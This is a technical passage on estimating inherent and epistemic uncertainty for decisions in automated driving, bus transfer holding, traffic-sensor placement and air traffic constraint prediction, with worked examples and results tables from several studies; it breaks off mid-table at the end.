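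The training loss is set to square errors smaller than 10, which include many of the errors in this task. Squaring draws the learned quantiles towards the middle, so they understate the spread of returns. For two equally likely returns less than 10 apart, the quantiles would have only a third of the true variance. Their variance is still useful for ranking decisions, but it is not a precise measurement.

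### Ten networks and two thresholds

For epistemic uncertainty, the agent uses an ensemble of ten networks. Each new experience has a 50% chance of entering each network's training memory, so the networks learn from different data. Each also has a fixed random component:

Z_{k,τ}(s, a) = f_{k,τ}(s, a) + β p_{k,τ}(s, a)

Here k is the network's index, s the situation and a the action. Training changes f but never p, whose weights are random, and β sets the size of p's contribution. During training, f learns to compensate for p in familiar situations, so the ten totals agree there, but it has no chance to learn this for unfamiliar situations, where the totals scatter. Ordinary ensembles lack this safeguard. Hoel and colleagues set β to 300. If β is too small, the totals are too similar in unfamiliar situations, and if it is too large, f has difficulty adapting.

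The agent prefers the action with the highest average return and calculates two variances for it:

inherent variance = Var_τ [ mean over k of Z_{k,τ} ]

epistemic variance = Var_k [ mean over τ of Z_{k,τ} ]

It calculates the inherent variance by averaging the networks' estimates at each quantile and measuring how much these averages vary across quantiles. It calculates the epistemic variance by averaging each network's quantiles and measuring how much these averages vary across networks. With only two networks and four quantiles, the calculation might look like this.

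| | Lowest quantile | Lower middle | Upper middle | Highest quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −8 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Network B | −4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | −6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The four averages in the bottom row have a variance of 27.5, and the two networks' means have a variance of 1. The standard deviations are about 5.2 and 1.

The designer sets a threshold for each standard deviation, σₐ for inherent and σₑ for epistemic uncertainty. If either estimate reaches its threshold, the truck takes the fallback action of stopping, provided it can still stop before the junction. If it cannot, it carries out the agent's choice, because stopping in the middle of the crossing could cause more collisions. At full speed, a warning is therefore useful only if it comes at least 37.5 metres before the stop line.

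The formulas can also put uncertainty in the wrong category, as also seen in the tests of separation. Suppose network A predicts a return of 3 with certainty, while network B predicts a 25% chance of −9 and a 75% chance of 7. Both means are 3, so the epistemic variance is zero, even though the networks disagree about the danger. The averaged quantiles are −3, 5, 5 and 5, which gives an inherent variance of 12. This mistake matters little for the truck, which stops in either case, but it would matter in a system that used epistemic uncertainty to choose which situations to add to its training.

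### Conditional value-at-risk

An agent can also be cautious without a threshold or fallback action if it judges each action by its worse outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of returns. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and lower values of α make the agent more risk-averse.

In the earlier example, "go" returns 8 nine times out of ten and −10 once. If stopping and crossing later always returns 5, "go" is better on average, with 6.2 against 5. At α = 0.5, only the worst five of the ten outcomes count. For "go", these are −10 and four returns of 8, which average 4.4, so the agent stops. With these returns, it prefers to stop whenever α is below 0.6.

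The designer has to choose α before training. Hoel and colleagues show why with a small decision problem. An agent trained to be risk-averse reaches a guaranteed return of 1. If the designer trains a risk-neutral agent and applies CVaR afterwards, the agent chooses a guaranteed return of 0. It estimates returns as if it will take a gamble later on, so it avoids the path leading there, although a cautious agent on that path would decline the gamble. By contrast, the designer can adjust the two thresholds after training.

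### What caution cost

In sparse traffic, one car entered the simulation every 10 seconds on average. A risk-neutral agent with a single distributional network collided in 10.8% of test runs and took 15.8 seconds to cross. With α at 0.5, the agent collided in only 0.1% of runs but took 24.0 seconds. A deep Q-network performed about as well as the risk-neutral agent, colliding in 10.7% of runs and taking 15.9 seconds.

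The risk-neutral agent had learned that a collision had a small chance of happening, but it drove through at full speed because that was the better policy under these rewards. Based on the average times and discounted to the start of the run, crossing fast is worth roughly 3.4 and crossing cautiously 2.9. If the collision penalty had been 30 instead of 10, the cautious policy would have been worth more. The high collision rate therefore reflects the designers' choice of penalty as much as the agent's indifference to risk. Hoel and colleagues argue against relying on larger penalties because rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training, though tripling one penalty is a modest change.

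In dense traffic, a car entered every 2 seconds on average, and the objects blocking the view stood further from the junction. The researchers trained each type of agent five times and tested every version on the same 1,000 runs.

| Agent | Setting | Collisions | Crossing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | – | 4.0% | 31.7 |
| One distributional network | α = 1 | 1.7% | 33.0 |
| One distributional network | α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 |
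| One distributional network | α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 |
| One distributional network | α = 1, σₐ = 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 |
| Ten distributional networks | No thresholds | 0.9% | 32.0 |
| Ten distributional networks | σₐ = 2.0 | 0.5% | 38.4 |
| Ten distributional networks | σₐ = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 |
| Ten distributional networks | σₐ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 |
| Ten distributional networks | σₐ = 1.5, σₑ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 |

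The last three rows are the best evidence for using two thresholds. With σₐ at 1.5, the truck collided in 0.3% of runs. Tightening σₐ to 1.0 removed these collisions but added almost 24 seconds to the average crossing. An epistemic threshold also removed them and added only 1.7 seconds. The collisions probably happened in situations that were rare in training, where the networks still disagreed. However, the evidence for a collision rate of zero is limited, because an agent with a true rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a collision.

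In a typical case of high inherent uncertainty, a car approaching from the west had slowed behind another car that was turning right, and its low speed suggested that it would turn too. The agent therefore preferred "go", but its return distribution included a small chance of a collision. The variance of the distribution was 12.0, so any σₐ below about 3.5 would have made the truck stop. If the only possible returns were 9 for crossing and −10 for a collision, a variance of 12.0 would correspond to a collision probability of about 3.4%, and a σₐ of 1.5 would correspond to about 0.6%.

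### Traffic faster than in training

To test the epistemic estimate, the researchers raised the maximum speed of the crossing cars in steps from 15 to 25 m/s. The truck started close to the junction at 7 m/s with a clear view, so hidden cars did not affect the results. Without an epistemic threshold, collisions became much more frequent as the cars got faster. Tighter thresholds reduced collisions almost to zero, but more runs timed out. In one case, a car was approaching from the east at 23 m/s. The truck pulled out and collided with it when no threshold was set, but waited when the threshold was applied.

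The fallback action causes the timeouts. Stopping doesn't make fast cars any more familiar to the model, so a truck that waits for its uncertainty to fall may wait until the run ends. Hoel and colleagues suggest adding such situations to the training simulation.

The test covers only one kind of unfamiliar situation, and the network received the car's speed as an input. Hidden traffic may not cause any disagreement. Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, describes such a failure, called observability blindness, in a simple motorway simulator. Five models predicted the agent's next observation, and their disagreement determined how closely the agent followed a teacher that had access to the full traffic situation. In the hardest version, each vehicle had a 50% chance of disappearing from view at every step. The models still soon agreed, because a hidden vehicle appeared as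 zeros in both the input and the correct answer, which made it trivial to predict. The teacher's influence fell almost to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. A fixed schedule that steadily reduced the influence achieved a higher average return (116.5 compared with 89.2), though each method had only three training runs. Haklidir proposes training the models to predict the full situation but did not test this.

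The truck's networks are less exposed to this failure because they predict returns, which include collisions with cars that were hidden when the truck made its choice. Hidden traffic therefore widens the estimated distribution of returns. But the networks learn from the training runs how often cars emerge. If three times as many cars were coming from behind the same building, the view from the truck could still look the same as in training, and neither estimate would reflect the added danger.

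### Limits of the simulation

Cars in the standard simulator brake when the truck pulls out in front of them, but Hoel and colleagues turned this off to get more collisions and clearer differences between agents. The collision rates are therefore useful for comparing agents but do not predict what would happen on a road. The agents also could not learn about drivers' responses to the truck, such as slowing down to let it through.

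The researchers varied the thresholds and reported the results for each value on the same test runs. They did not confirm any pair of thresholds on separate runs, so the combination of 1.5 and 1.0 may not work as well elsewhere. Suitable thresholds also depend on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward would double both standard deviations, so the same thresholds would stop the truck far more often. The ten distributional networks took 96 hours to train on a desktop computer, compared with 12 hours for the deep Q-network.

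### Trusting the most pessimistic model

A threshold tells a vehicle when to reject its preferred action, but an ensemble can also help it choose a better one. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several models to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. Their planner finds the lowest score that any model gives to each path, then picks the path whose lowest score is highest:

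chosen plan = the plan y that maximizes min_k log q_k(y)

where q_k(y) is the likelihood that model k assigns to plan y. Suppose three models score three plans at an unfamiliar roundabout from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight across the island | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Turn left immediately | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Slow down and follow the curve | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |

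A planner that uses the average drives across the island because two of the three models make the same mistake, while the worst-case planner follows the curve. The worst-case rule responds to epistemic uncertainty because it guards against relying on the wrong model, whereas CVaR guards against bad chance outcomes within a model's predictions. The worst-case rule always produces a plan, so it needs neither a threshold nor a fallback action. It would not help if all three models made the same mistake.

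Filos and colleagues trained their models on one simulated town and tested them on types of road the town did not have. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

| Road type | Runs | One model | Average of models | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 70 | 74.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills | 40 | 70.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

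Both ensemble rules clearly improved on a single model. The evidence for choosing the worst case over the average is weak, since it did better by only two runs each on turns and roundabouts and worse by four runs on hills. The car still failed on most roundabouts. Filos and colleagues therefore added a threshold after all. When the models' scores for the chosen plan vary too much, the car can hand control to a person or switch to a safe default.

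### Newer simulated drivers

Studies from 2026 have changed how the thresholds work. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) derives them from recent uncertainty values, so they no longer depend on the size of the rewards. The agent learned to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a camera and a laser scanner. During training, whenever its inherent or epistemic uncertainty was unusually high, it followed the simulator's rule-based driver for five steps, then drove without advice for at least five. It could follow this advice for up to half of its training steps. In the tests, it drove without the rule-based driver.

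The agent completed 73.5% of runs in fairly dense traffic and 60.7% in the densest, compared with 67.0% and 55.3% for a distributional agent trained without advice. Raising the advice allowance to 75% of the training steps lowered the success rates to 64.2% and 47.1%, which the researchers attribute to overreliance on the expert.

They also compared two measures of epistemic uncertainty that can detect a disagreement the truck's formula misses, where two networks predict the same average return but different dangers. One measures the distance between the networks' whole return distributions, and the other measures how much their CVaR estimates vary. The CVaR version did slightly better in most settings.

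In a final test, the car braked to a stop whenever its inherent uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. This raised the success rate to 76.1% in the easier traffic and 67.2% in the densest. One drawback of a percentile threshold is that, in traffic like the validation set, it stops the car on about one decision in ten, whether that traffic is dangerous or harmless.

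Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, object to abrupt switches to a backup policy because they rely on hand-chosen thresholds. Their agent has five networks with fixed random components and uses CVaR at the 0.25 level. A separate controller limits how quickly the gap to another vehicle may shrink. It relaxes this limit when the agent's total uncertainty is low, starts to tighten it above the 95th percentile, and tightens it twice as steeply above the 97.5th. The designers still choose cut-offs, but crossing one changes the car's behaviour gradually.

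At simulated junctions where other cars gave way according to road priority, the agent completed 92.3% of runs, and 4.5% ended in a collision or traffic violation. Without the controller, violations rose to 10.1%. With a fixed, strict limit, the agent got stuck in 82% to 86% of runs and completed only about 9%. Li and colleagues credit the uncertainty estimate with preventing the agent from getting stuck. But their design relaxes the limit for roughly 95% of decisions, and they did not test a somewhat looser fixed limit, which might have prevented much of the problem without an uncertainty estimate. Relaxing the limit also removes its mathematical guarantee, because the gap can then shrink below the safe minimum.

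In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether epistemic uncertainty predicts failure. They trained one network to control all 32 road users in each simulated scene, so every vehicle could react to the others, which the cars around the truck could not do. Half of the vehicles earned an extra reward for increasing the epistemic uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours, estimated with five passes of Monte Carlo dropout. This reward led them into situations that the network handled poorly, and the other half learned to drive safely through them.

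The researchers then sorted about 113,000 simulated drivers on 10,000 new maps into ten equal groups by epistemic uncertainty. In the lowest group, 1.01% collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 14.96% in the highest. The researchers also fitted a simple curve to the training maps to convert uncertainty into a probability of failure. On the new maps, these probabilities differed from the observed rates by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The estimate therefore identifies difficult situations, but lack of knowledge may not be what makes them difficult, because crowded junctions could raise both the estimate and the unavoidable risk.

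The training method also helped on maps from other datasets. The share of runs that reached the goal without a collision rose from 97.97% with ordinary training to 99.12% on nuPlan, and from 78.03% to 82.39% on Argoverse 2. In these tests, the surrounding vehicles replayed recorded movements and did not react. On the original Waymo maps, the collision rate was slightly higher, at 2.25% compared with 1.92% for ordinary training. The rewards left out traffic rules such as right of way, so a successful run could include illegal driving.

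Marvi and colleagues did not use the uncertainty estimate to control the vehicles during the tests. Their figures suggest that a threshold set to stop the tenth of drivers with the highest uncertainty would have caught roughly two-fifths of all failures. About 85% of the drivers it stopped would have finished safely anyway.

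## Predicting bus travel times and deciding when to hold a bus

Suppose a bus is ready to leave a stop, but some passengers who want to change to it are on another bus that is running late. If the driver waits, everyone on board loses time. If the driver leaves, the passengers on the late bus have to wait for the next departure. An operator can measure both losses in passenger-minutes and work out how likely the late bus must be to arrive soon to justify waiting.

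### The cost of one more minute

Suppose 20 passengers are aboard, the operator expects 5 more from the late bus, and the next departure is 15 minutes away. Holding for one more minute costs 20 passenger-minutes. A saved connection spares 5 people a wait of 15 minutes, so it is worth 75. If p is the chance that the late bus arrives within that minute, waiting pays when

75p > 20

which means that p must exceed about 27%. If the minute passes and the bus has not come, the driver applies the rule again.

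This one-step rule ignores everything beyond the next minute. If the late bus is certain to arrive in exactly two minutes, its chance of arriving in the next minute is zero and the driver leaves. Yet a two-minute hold would cost 40 passenger-minutes and save 65, since the next departure would by then be 13 minutes away. Daganzo and Anderson (2016), in *Coordinating Transit Transfers in Real Time*, avoid this mistake by calculating the longest hold worth making:

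longest hold = T × H / (ρA + T)

Here T is the number of transferring passengers, A is the number aboard, and H is the time until the next departure. The factor ρ is the share of the holding delay that remains when passengers aboard get off, which is 1 if the driver makes up none of the lost time. In the example, the longest hold is 5 × 15 / 25, or 3 minutes.

When the arrival time is uncertain, with a standard deviation of σ, they subtract √3 × σ from this 3-minute limit. A σ of 1 minute reduces it to about 1.3 minutes. Their formula assumes that a bus may arrive later than forecast but never earlier, and √3 × σ is the average extra delay under that assumption. The rule is therefore still to hold for any bus whose average arrival time is within 3 minutes. The spread has no further effect because a driver who decides to hold must wait until the other bus comes, however late it is. The spread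 would matter if the driver could stop waiting before then.

Daganzo and Anderson checked their method at a station in Oakland, California, where passengers change from trains to buses. The method would have held one of four buses and cut the total delay from 82 to 57 passenger-minutes, but four departures are too few to show how much it would reduce delays in regular use.

Both rules leave out some of the people affected. Kolcheva, Legrain and Trépanier (2025), in *Data Driven Synchronization Strategies of a Bus Line in a Transit Network*, point out that a hold also delays passengers waiting at later stops. Ten such passengers would raise the delay from each minute of holding to 30 passenger-minutes and the threshold to 40%. Most people also dislike waiting at a stop more than sitting in a bus. If every minute at a stop counts double, each minute of holding counts as 40 passenger-minutes,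 the saved connection counts as 150, and the threshold returns to 27%. The number of transferring passengers is also uncertain, and with only two the original threshold would be 67%. A late bus also picks up more people at each stop, which delays it further and can leave it just ahead of the bus behind.

### Forecasts for two Copenhagen lines

To use any of these rules, an operator needs the probability distribution of the arrival time. *Short-term bus travel time prediction for transfer synchronization with intelligent uncertainty handling* (Petersen, Parslov and Rodrigues, 2021; journal version 2023) predicted this distribution for two express lines that meet in the Copenhagen suburbs. The study came from the Technical University of Denmark and the transport agency Movia. Smart cards recorded more than 1,100 transfers from line 300S to line 200S in October 2020, and the true number was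 probably above 3,000 because only about 30% of passengers used the cards. A missed connection delayed passengers by about 15 minutes on average.

The data covered 17 weeks in 2020 and contained more than 500,000 travel times between neighbouring stops. The researchers trained their models on the first 13 weeks, tuned them on the next two and tested them on the last two. Each model used travel times from the previous eight hours to predict those for the next 45 minutes, in 15-minute steps.

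The first model predicts the average travel time and several quantiles for each link between stops. The 90% quantile, for example, is the travel time that nine buses in ten should not exceed. Like the truck's networks, the model learns the quantiles through training that penalizes estimates that are too high differently from those that are too low.

Quantiles for separate links cannot be added to get the quantile for a whole route. If two links each have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the 95% quantile of each is 49 seconds above its average. If their delays are independent, the 95% quantile for the two together is only 70 seconds above the average, because both links are rarely slow at once. Petersen and colleagues therefore fitted a normal curve to each link's quantiles, drew 500 random travel times from each curve and added them up along the route. This method assumes that delays on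 different links are independent, but rain or a cautious driver would slow many links at once. For 39 links with a standard deviation of 10 seconds each, the total has a standard deviation of 62 seconds if the delays are independent and 390 seconds if every link is slow at the same time.

The second model is a Bayesian neural network. The researchers measured its uncertainty by the spread of its predictions across different draws of the weights. In theory, this spread reflects epistemic uncertainty, while the quantiles mainly describe inherent variability. The researchers tested both as estimates of total uncertainty and did not split either into inherent and epistemic parts.

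The table shows how often the actual travel time along all 39 links of line 300S fell within the stated interval. The Kalman filter, an older statistical method, served as a baseline.

| | Quantile model | Bayesian model | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval, 15 minutes ahead | 94% | 94% | 81% |
| 95% interval, 45 minutes ahead | 92% | 74% | 89% |
| 80% interval, 15 minutes ahead | 79% | 70% | 65% |
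| 80% interval, 45 minutes ahead | 77% | 50% | 75% |
| Typical error, 15 minutes ahead (seconds) | 153 | 179 | 157 |
| Typical error, 45 minutes ahead (seconds) | 169 | 179 | 183 |

The quantile model was close to its targets throughout, although its 95% intervals stayed at 591 seconds when its errors grew. The Bayesian model's intervals shrank from 653 to 381 seconds as it predicted further ahead, while its errors stayed the same. A purely epistemic spread would not easily explain the Bayesian model's good coverage at 15 minutes, because it would leave out the ordinary variation from traffic lights and boarding passengers. The model's weights had probably absorbed some of that variation.

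### What the holding rule changed

Petersen and colleagues then applied the forecasts to 446 scheduled connections from the test weeks. Line 200S starts at a train station a few stops before the transfer site. Under their rule, a 200S bus should wait for the predicted difference between the two buses' arrival times, with 80% of the wait at the station, where more people can board in the meantime, and 20% at the transfer site.

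In the original records, buses on line 200S were delayed by an average of 81 seconds at the transfer site when they kept the connection and 48 seconds when they broke it. With the rule, the average was 32 seconds. The researchers describe this as a reduction of 60% compared with kept connections or 33% compared with broken ones, but much of the waiting had only moved to the station, where passengers already on board would still have to wait. They did not report how many connections the rule would save or how it would affect total travel time. They also did not compare it with a rule based on average forecasts alone, so the uncertainty estimates may have contributed little to the improvement. The 80% share was arbitrary, and the calculation assumed that drivers would follow every instruction.

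*Real-time Bus Travel Time Prediction and Reliability Quantification* (Sun, Spall and colleagues, 2025) also models a travel time distribution for each link, with a spread that varies with conditions.

### Choosing among sampled futures

A later simulation gives better evidence that uncertainty estimates improve the decision itself. *Online Stochastic Optimization for Real-Time Transfer Synchronization in Public Transportation Networks* (Kolcheva, Legrain and Trépanier, 2024) used a month of ticket and location data from Laval, Canada. Each time a simulated bus left a stop, the program generated 20 possible futures for the next 15 stops, with different travel times, passenger numbers and connecting buses. It then chose how long to hold the bus at the next stop. Unlike the simpler rules, it took into account the effects on people waiting further along the line.

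One version of the program chose the action that was best in the largest number of futures. Another added up each action's regret, meaning the passenger time lost compared with the best action in each future, and chose the action with the smallest total. Suppose the late bus in the earlier example arrives within a minute in 8 of 20 futures. Leaving is best in the other 12, so the first version chooses to leave. But leaving has a regret of 55 in each of the 8 futures, or 440 in total, while waiting has a regret of 20 in each of the 12, or 240 in total. The second version therefore chooses to wait, which is consistent with the 27% rule.

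Counting futures did not improve on taking no action. The table shows the other methods' results on 27 lines when holding was the only action allowed.

| Method | Passengers who missed a transfer | Reduction in total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 6.09% | – |
| One future based on historical averages | 4.21% | 1.53% |
| Smallest regret over 20 futures | 3.47% | 2.39% |
| Perfect knowledge of the next 15 stops | 1.62% | 4.21% |

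Replacing averages with a range of possible futures therefore prevented some of the remaining missed transfers. The gap between 3.47% and 1.62% is the most that better forecasts could add in this setting. Perfect knowledge would also include chance events that no model could predict, so the gap doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Research on demand-responsive transport, which adjusts routes to where people want to travel, also supports using the whole distribution. In *Machine Learning Methods for Transportation under Uncertainty*, Peled, Pereira and colleagues (2021) planned routes for a hypothetical campus shuttle and found that using the full distribution of demand mostly worked better than planning for the median or the worst case. This was true even though they chose the most frequent solution, the approach that failed in Laval. In a separate simulation of bus fleets,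 rare large errors and the skew of the error distribution affected performance most. Two forecasts with the same variance can therefore lead to different results, and the normal curves in the Copenhagen study would not capture some of that difference.

### When the source of uncertainty matters

None of these methods separates inherent from epistemic uncertainty. This is consistent with the earlier argument that the source of uncertainty does not matter to someone who must act now on the information available. Laña, Olabarrieta and Del Ser (2022), in *Measuring the Confidence of Traffic Forecasting Models*, go further and suggest that separating the two may be infeasible, and even irrelevant as long as total uncertainty can be reduced.

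In one version of the holding example, the late bus is in ordinary traffic and has a 30% chance of arriving in any given minute. In another, it is equally likely to be on its normal route, with a 60% chance of arriving each minute, or on a diversion that will keep it from arriving, so its chance of arriving in the first minute is also 30%. Waiting one minute has an expected gain of 0.3 × 75 − 20, or 2.5 passenger-minutes, in both cases. If the driver could only choose between leaving now and leaving after one minute, the source of the uncertainty would not affect the decision.

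If the bus has not arrived after that minute, the chance that it arrives in the next minute is still 30% in ordinary traffic. In the other case, the bus's absence raises the probability of a diversion from 50% to 71%, and the chance of arrival falls to 17%. The threshold has risen to 29% because the next departure is now 14 minutes away, so the driver should wait again in the first case and leave in the second.

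The value of radioing the late bus's driver also depends on why the arrival time is uncertain. A driver in ordinary traffic may not be able to improve on the 30% estimate, but a driver on a diversion can report it. If the bus is on its normal route, waiting has an expected gain of 25 passenger-minutes. If it isn't, the operator avoids a useless hold. Calling raises the average gain from 2.5 to 12.5, so the call is worth 10 passenger-minutes. With 20 people aboard, the call is worth making if it delays them by less than about 30 seconds.

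Waiting for new information can help in either case. In Oakland, the standard deviation of bus forecasts was 1.1 minutes for arrivals up to 33 minutes away and half a minute for arrivals within 10 minutes. A new position report may show that a bus has just cleared a queue, which a model could not have predicted from any amount of past data. More training data would help only with the diversion, for example by teaching the model which roadworks cause one. Laña and colleagues are right that reducing the total uncertainty is what matters, but an operator has to know where the uncertainty comes from to choose a remedy that will reduce it. A model's estimates of inherent and epistemic uncertainty may not identify the source reliably, because many methods separate the two poorly.

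### Traffic on roads without sensors

Separating inherent from epistemic uncertainty should also help in deciding where to install traffic sensors. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data*, estimated traffic volumes across Madrid. Only 2,371 of the 26,166 road segments in their network have fixed sensors. They combined the sensor readings with data from vehicles that report their positions, which make up 2% to 10% of traffic. To test the model, they hid 60% of the sensors and compared its estimates with the hidden readings.

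The model outputs a mean and a variance for each place and time, and the variance represents inherent uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, it draws different city-wide traffic patterns that fit the visible readings. When sensors are sparse, many patterns can fit, so the estimates for roads without sensors vary more. Monte Carlo dropout is used to include uncertainty about the network's weights. The model runs 30 times, with a new pattern and new dropout each time, and the usual formula then splits the total variance into inherent and epistemic parts.

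The model was more accurate than seven alternatives. Its 95% intervals contained 93% of the actual values when it estimated current traffic at hidden sensors, 92% when it forecast traffic there and 96% when it forecast traffic at visible sensors. One alternative had wider intervals for current traffic at hidden sensors, but they contained only 87% of the actual values.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that dropout captures epistemic uncertainty, because coverage at hidden sensors fell sharply without it. Their own comparison suggests that the repeated sampling contributes less than this conclusion implies.

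| Version | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average error in traffic volume |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout in training and prediction | 94% | 25.6 |
| Dropout in training only | 90% | 27.3 |
| No dropout | 78% | 29.7 |

Most of the improvement in coverage came from using dropout during training, which also made the predictions more accurate. Sampling at prediction time raised coverage by another 4 percentage points.

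The researchers also simulated sensor failures by removing 100 sensors a day for three days. At worst, the model kept 97% of its original performance, compared with about 90% for two strong alternatives. It did not need retraining because it had learned to work with different sets of sensors. This test measured accuracy, not whether the intervals remained calibrated as sensors failed. All the data came from one city in August 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the model elsewhere. Its calibration is also unknown on the roughly 24,000 segments without sensors, which may differ from the roads where the city chose to install them.

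To test sensor placement, Zhou and colleagues started with 948 visible sensors and repeatedly added one where the model was most uncertain. They reached a set level of accuracy with about 400 new sensors. Choosing roads by their importance as through routes took about 500, and choosing at random took about 700. However, they ranked the roads by total uncertainty, so the experiment does not show whether epistemic uncertainty would have worked better. Total uncertainty may suit this task because a sensor measures the traffic on its own road, including variation that no model could predict from elsewhere. If the aim were to improve estimates for other roads, epistemic uncertainty should in theory work better, because a sensor on an erratic road can add little to the model's accuracy elsewhere even when that road's total uncertainty is high.

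Vehicle reports helped the model even more than extra sensors did. It estimated traffic on unobserved roads better with the reports and 10% of the sensors than with 90% of the sensors and no reports.

### Checking forecasts every day

Bus and traffic forecasts differ from the predictions used for braking or landing because their errors are frequent, do little harm and soon become visible. The late bus arrives whether or not the connecting bus waited for it, so the operator can check every forecast. When an automated car stops for a possible collision, it may never become clear whether the stop was necessary.

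If an operator issues 1,000 forecasts a day with 90% intervals, about 100 arrivals should fall outside them. If the errors were independent, the count would usually be between 80 and 120, so 160 misses in one day would be a clear warning. Real counts vary more because one storm delays many buses. Laña and colleagues recommend this kind of count for detecting traffic changes that require updating the model. An operator can also check peak hours and individual routes separately, so that good forecasts on quiet roads do not hide poor ones elsewhere.

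Because errors do little harm, it is also practical to test a holding rule in ordinary service. Mass Transit's *From Research to Practice* describes trials on three routes in Atlanta and San Antonio in 2017. Dispatchers used predictions to tell drivers how long to hold so that vehicles stayed evenly spaced. The method replaced the timetable for several hours at a time and reduced bunching and large gaps between vehicles.

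The last bus of the evening needs more care, because a missed connection could leave a passenger stranded until morning. It also runs only once a day, so an operator would need more than three months to collect 100 forecasts for it on a single route.

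## Air traffic planning and the display of uncertainty to people

Hours before departure, an airline plans a flight's route, altitudes and fuel without knowing exactly how controllers will handle the flight. That depends partly on letters of agreement, which are standing arrangements for how one air traffic control centre hands flights over to the next. A letter might require flights to a certain airport to descend to 28,000 feet before they cross the boundary between two centres. Controllers can waive such a constraint, for instance by letting a flight stay higher for longer. *Probabilistic Constraints Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification in Trajectory Based Operations (TBO)* (De Falco and Karaarslan, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether controllers will apply the constraint. EUROCONTROL, which manages Europe's air traffic network, did the work as part of the European research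 programme SESAR.

### Why planners want the answer

European air traffic management is moving towards trajectory-based operations. ENAC (2025), a French aviation university, describes this as building, sharing and agreeing on one trajectory for each flight, in latitude, longitude, altitude and time. At present, the parties often calculate different trajectories. Airlines do not systematically include the constraints in letters of agreement, because their flight plans can be accepted without them. EUROCONTROL's Network Manager then calculates its own version with these constraints and sends it to the control centres. The two versions can place the top of descent, where the aircraft leaves its cruising height, many kilometres apart. During the flight, the aircraft's computer predicts a descent based on the airline's plan, while the controller expects a different one.

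Airlines could remove the mismatch by planning for every constraint, but they would have to carry more fuel. They would rather plan only for those that controllers are likely to apply.

Planners also need to know which constraints exist. Letters of agreement are text documents that the public cannot obtain, so Christiaen (2026), in *Detection and Analysis of Inter-ANSP Agreements in European Air Traffic Management*, tries to reconstruct their contents from 28 days of flight records. The model explained 93% of the variation in latitude and 95% of the variation in longitude at the points where flights entered a sector. This can still leave large errors. If the entry points have an east–west standard deviation of 100 km, explaining 95% of the variation leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 22 km. The analysis also found unwritten rules that controllers routinely follow. In a presentation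 on Europe's move to a new flight plan format, Olivia Nunez of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the research programme, warned that the format would bring limited benefits unless control providers maintain a catalogue of the constraints planners must consider.

### From past flights to a probability

De Falco and Karaarslan used planned and flown trajectories from all of 2023. The archives did not record constraints, so they ran the Network Manager's algorithm on both trajectories of each flight to find them. If a constraint appeared in both, they counted it as applied. This gave nearly ten million examples, of which 45% were applied.

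The model has 15 inputs, including the month, day and hour, the aircraft and its operator, the two airports, the position and height of the trajectory point, and the identifier of the constraint. None describes the weather or the traffic on the day. Planners can therefore use the model at any time before departure, but variation caused by a thunderstorm or a busy sector appears random. Adding a weather forecast to the inputs might make some of this variation predictable.

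The examples have a weakness that more data would not correct. If a flight takes another route, the constraint disappears from the flown trajectory and the example counts as "not applied", although no controller decided to waive it. Suppose that 10% of flights take another route and controllers apply the constraint to 60% of the rest. The recorded rate will be 54%, and a model trained on ten times as many flights will still give that figure to a planner who needs the rate on the planned route, which is 60%. De Falco and Karaarslan acknowledge the problem and want future versions to identify trajectories that are too different to compare.

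The model is built from decision trees, which sort examples into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. CatBoost, a widely used program, adds the trees one at a time so that each corrects some of the remaining error. The researchers trained an ensemble of 50 such models, each on a random resample of the training data, and averaged their probabilities to get the prediction.

With a cut-off of 50%, the ensemble was right for 82% of the test examples. Always predicting "not applied" would be right for about 55%. Predicting from how often controllers applied each constraint in the past would be a more demanding comparison, especially since the constraint's identifier was one of the three most influential inputs, but the researchers do not report one. They also split the examples at random, so points from the same flight may appear in both the training and the test data, and the test does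 not show how well the model predicts flights in a later year.

They do not report calibration either. A model could also be right 82% of the time while giving every constraint a probability of either 99% or 1%, but those probabilities would be far too extreme. The training loss penalizes confident errors, which encourages calibration but does not guarantee it. An airline needs calibrated probabilities because it has to weigh them against costs. If planning for a constraint costs €20 in extra fuel, and failing to plan for one that is then applied costs €50, the airline should plan for it whenever the probability exceeds 20/50, or 40%, rather than use the 50% cut-off that gave the best accuracy.

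### Two forecasts of 50%

Two constraints might each have a 50% chance of affecting tomorrow's flight. Controllers have applied one, from a long-standing agreement, to 500 of 1,000 similar flights, and the other, from a new agreement, to two of four. If every rate was equally plausible before the first flight, the two cases compare as follows.

| | Long-standing agreement | New agreement |
|---|---|---|
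| Chance for the next flight | 50% | 50% |
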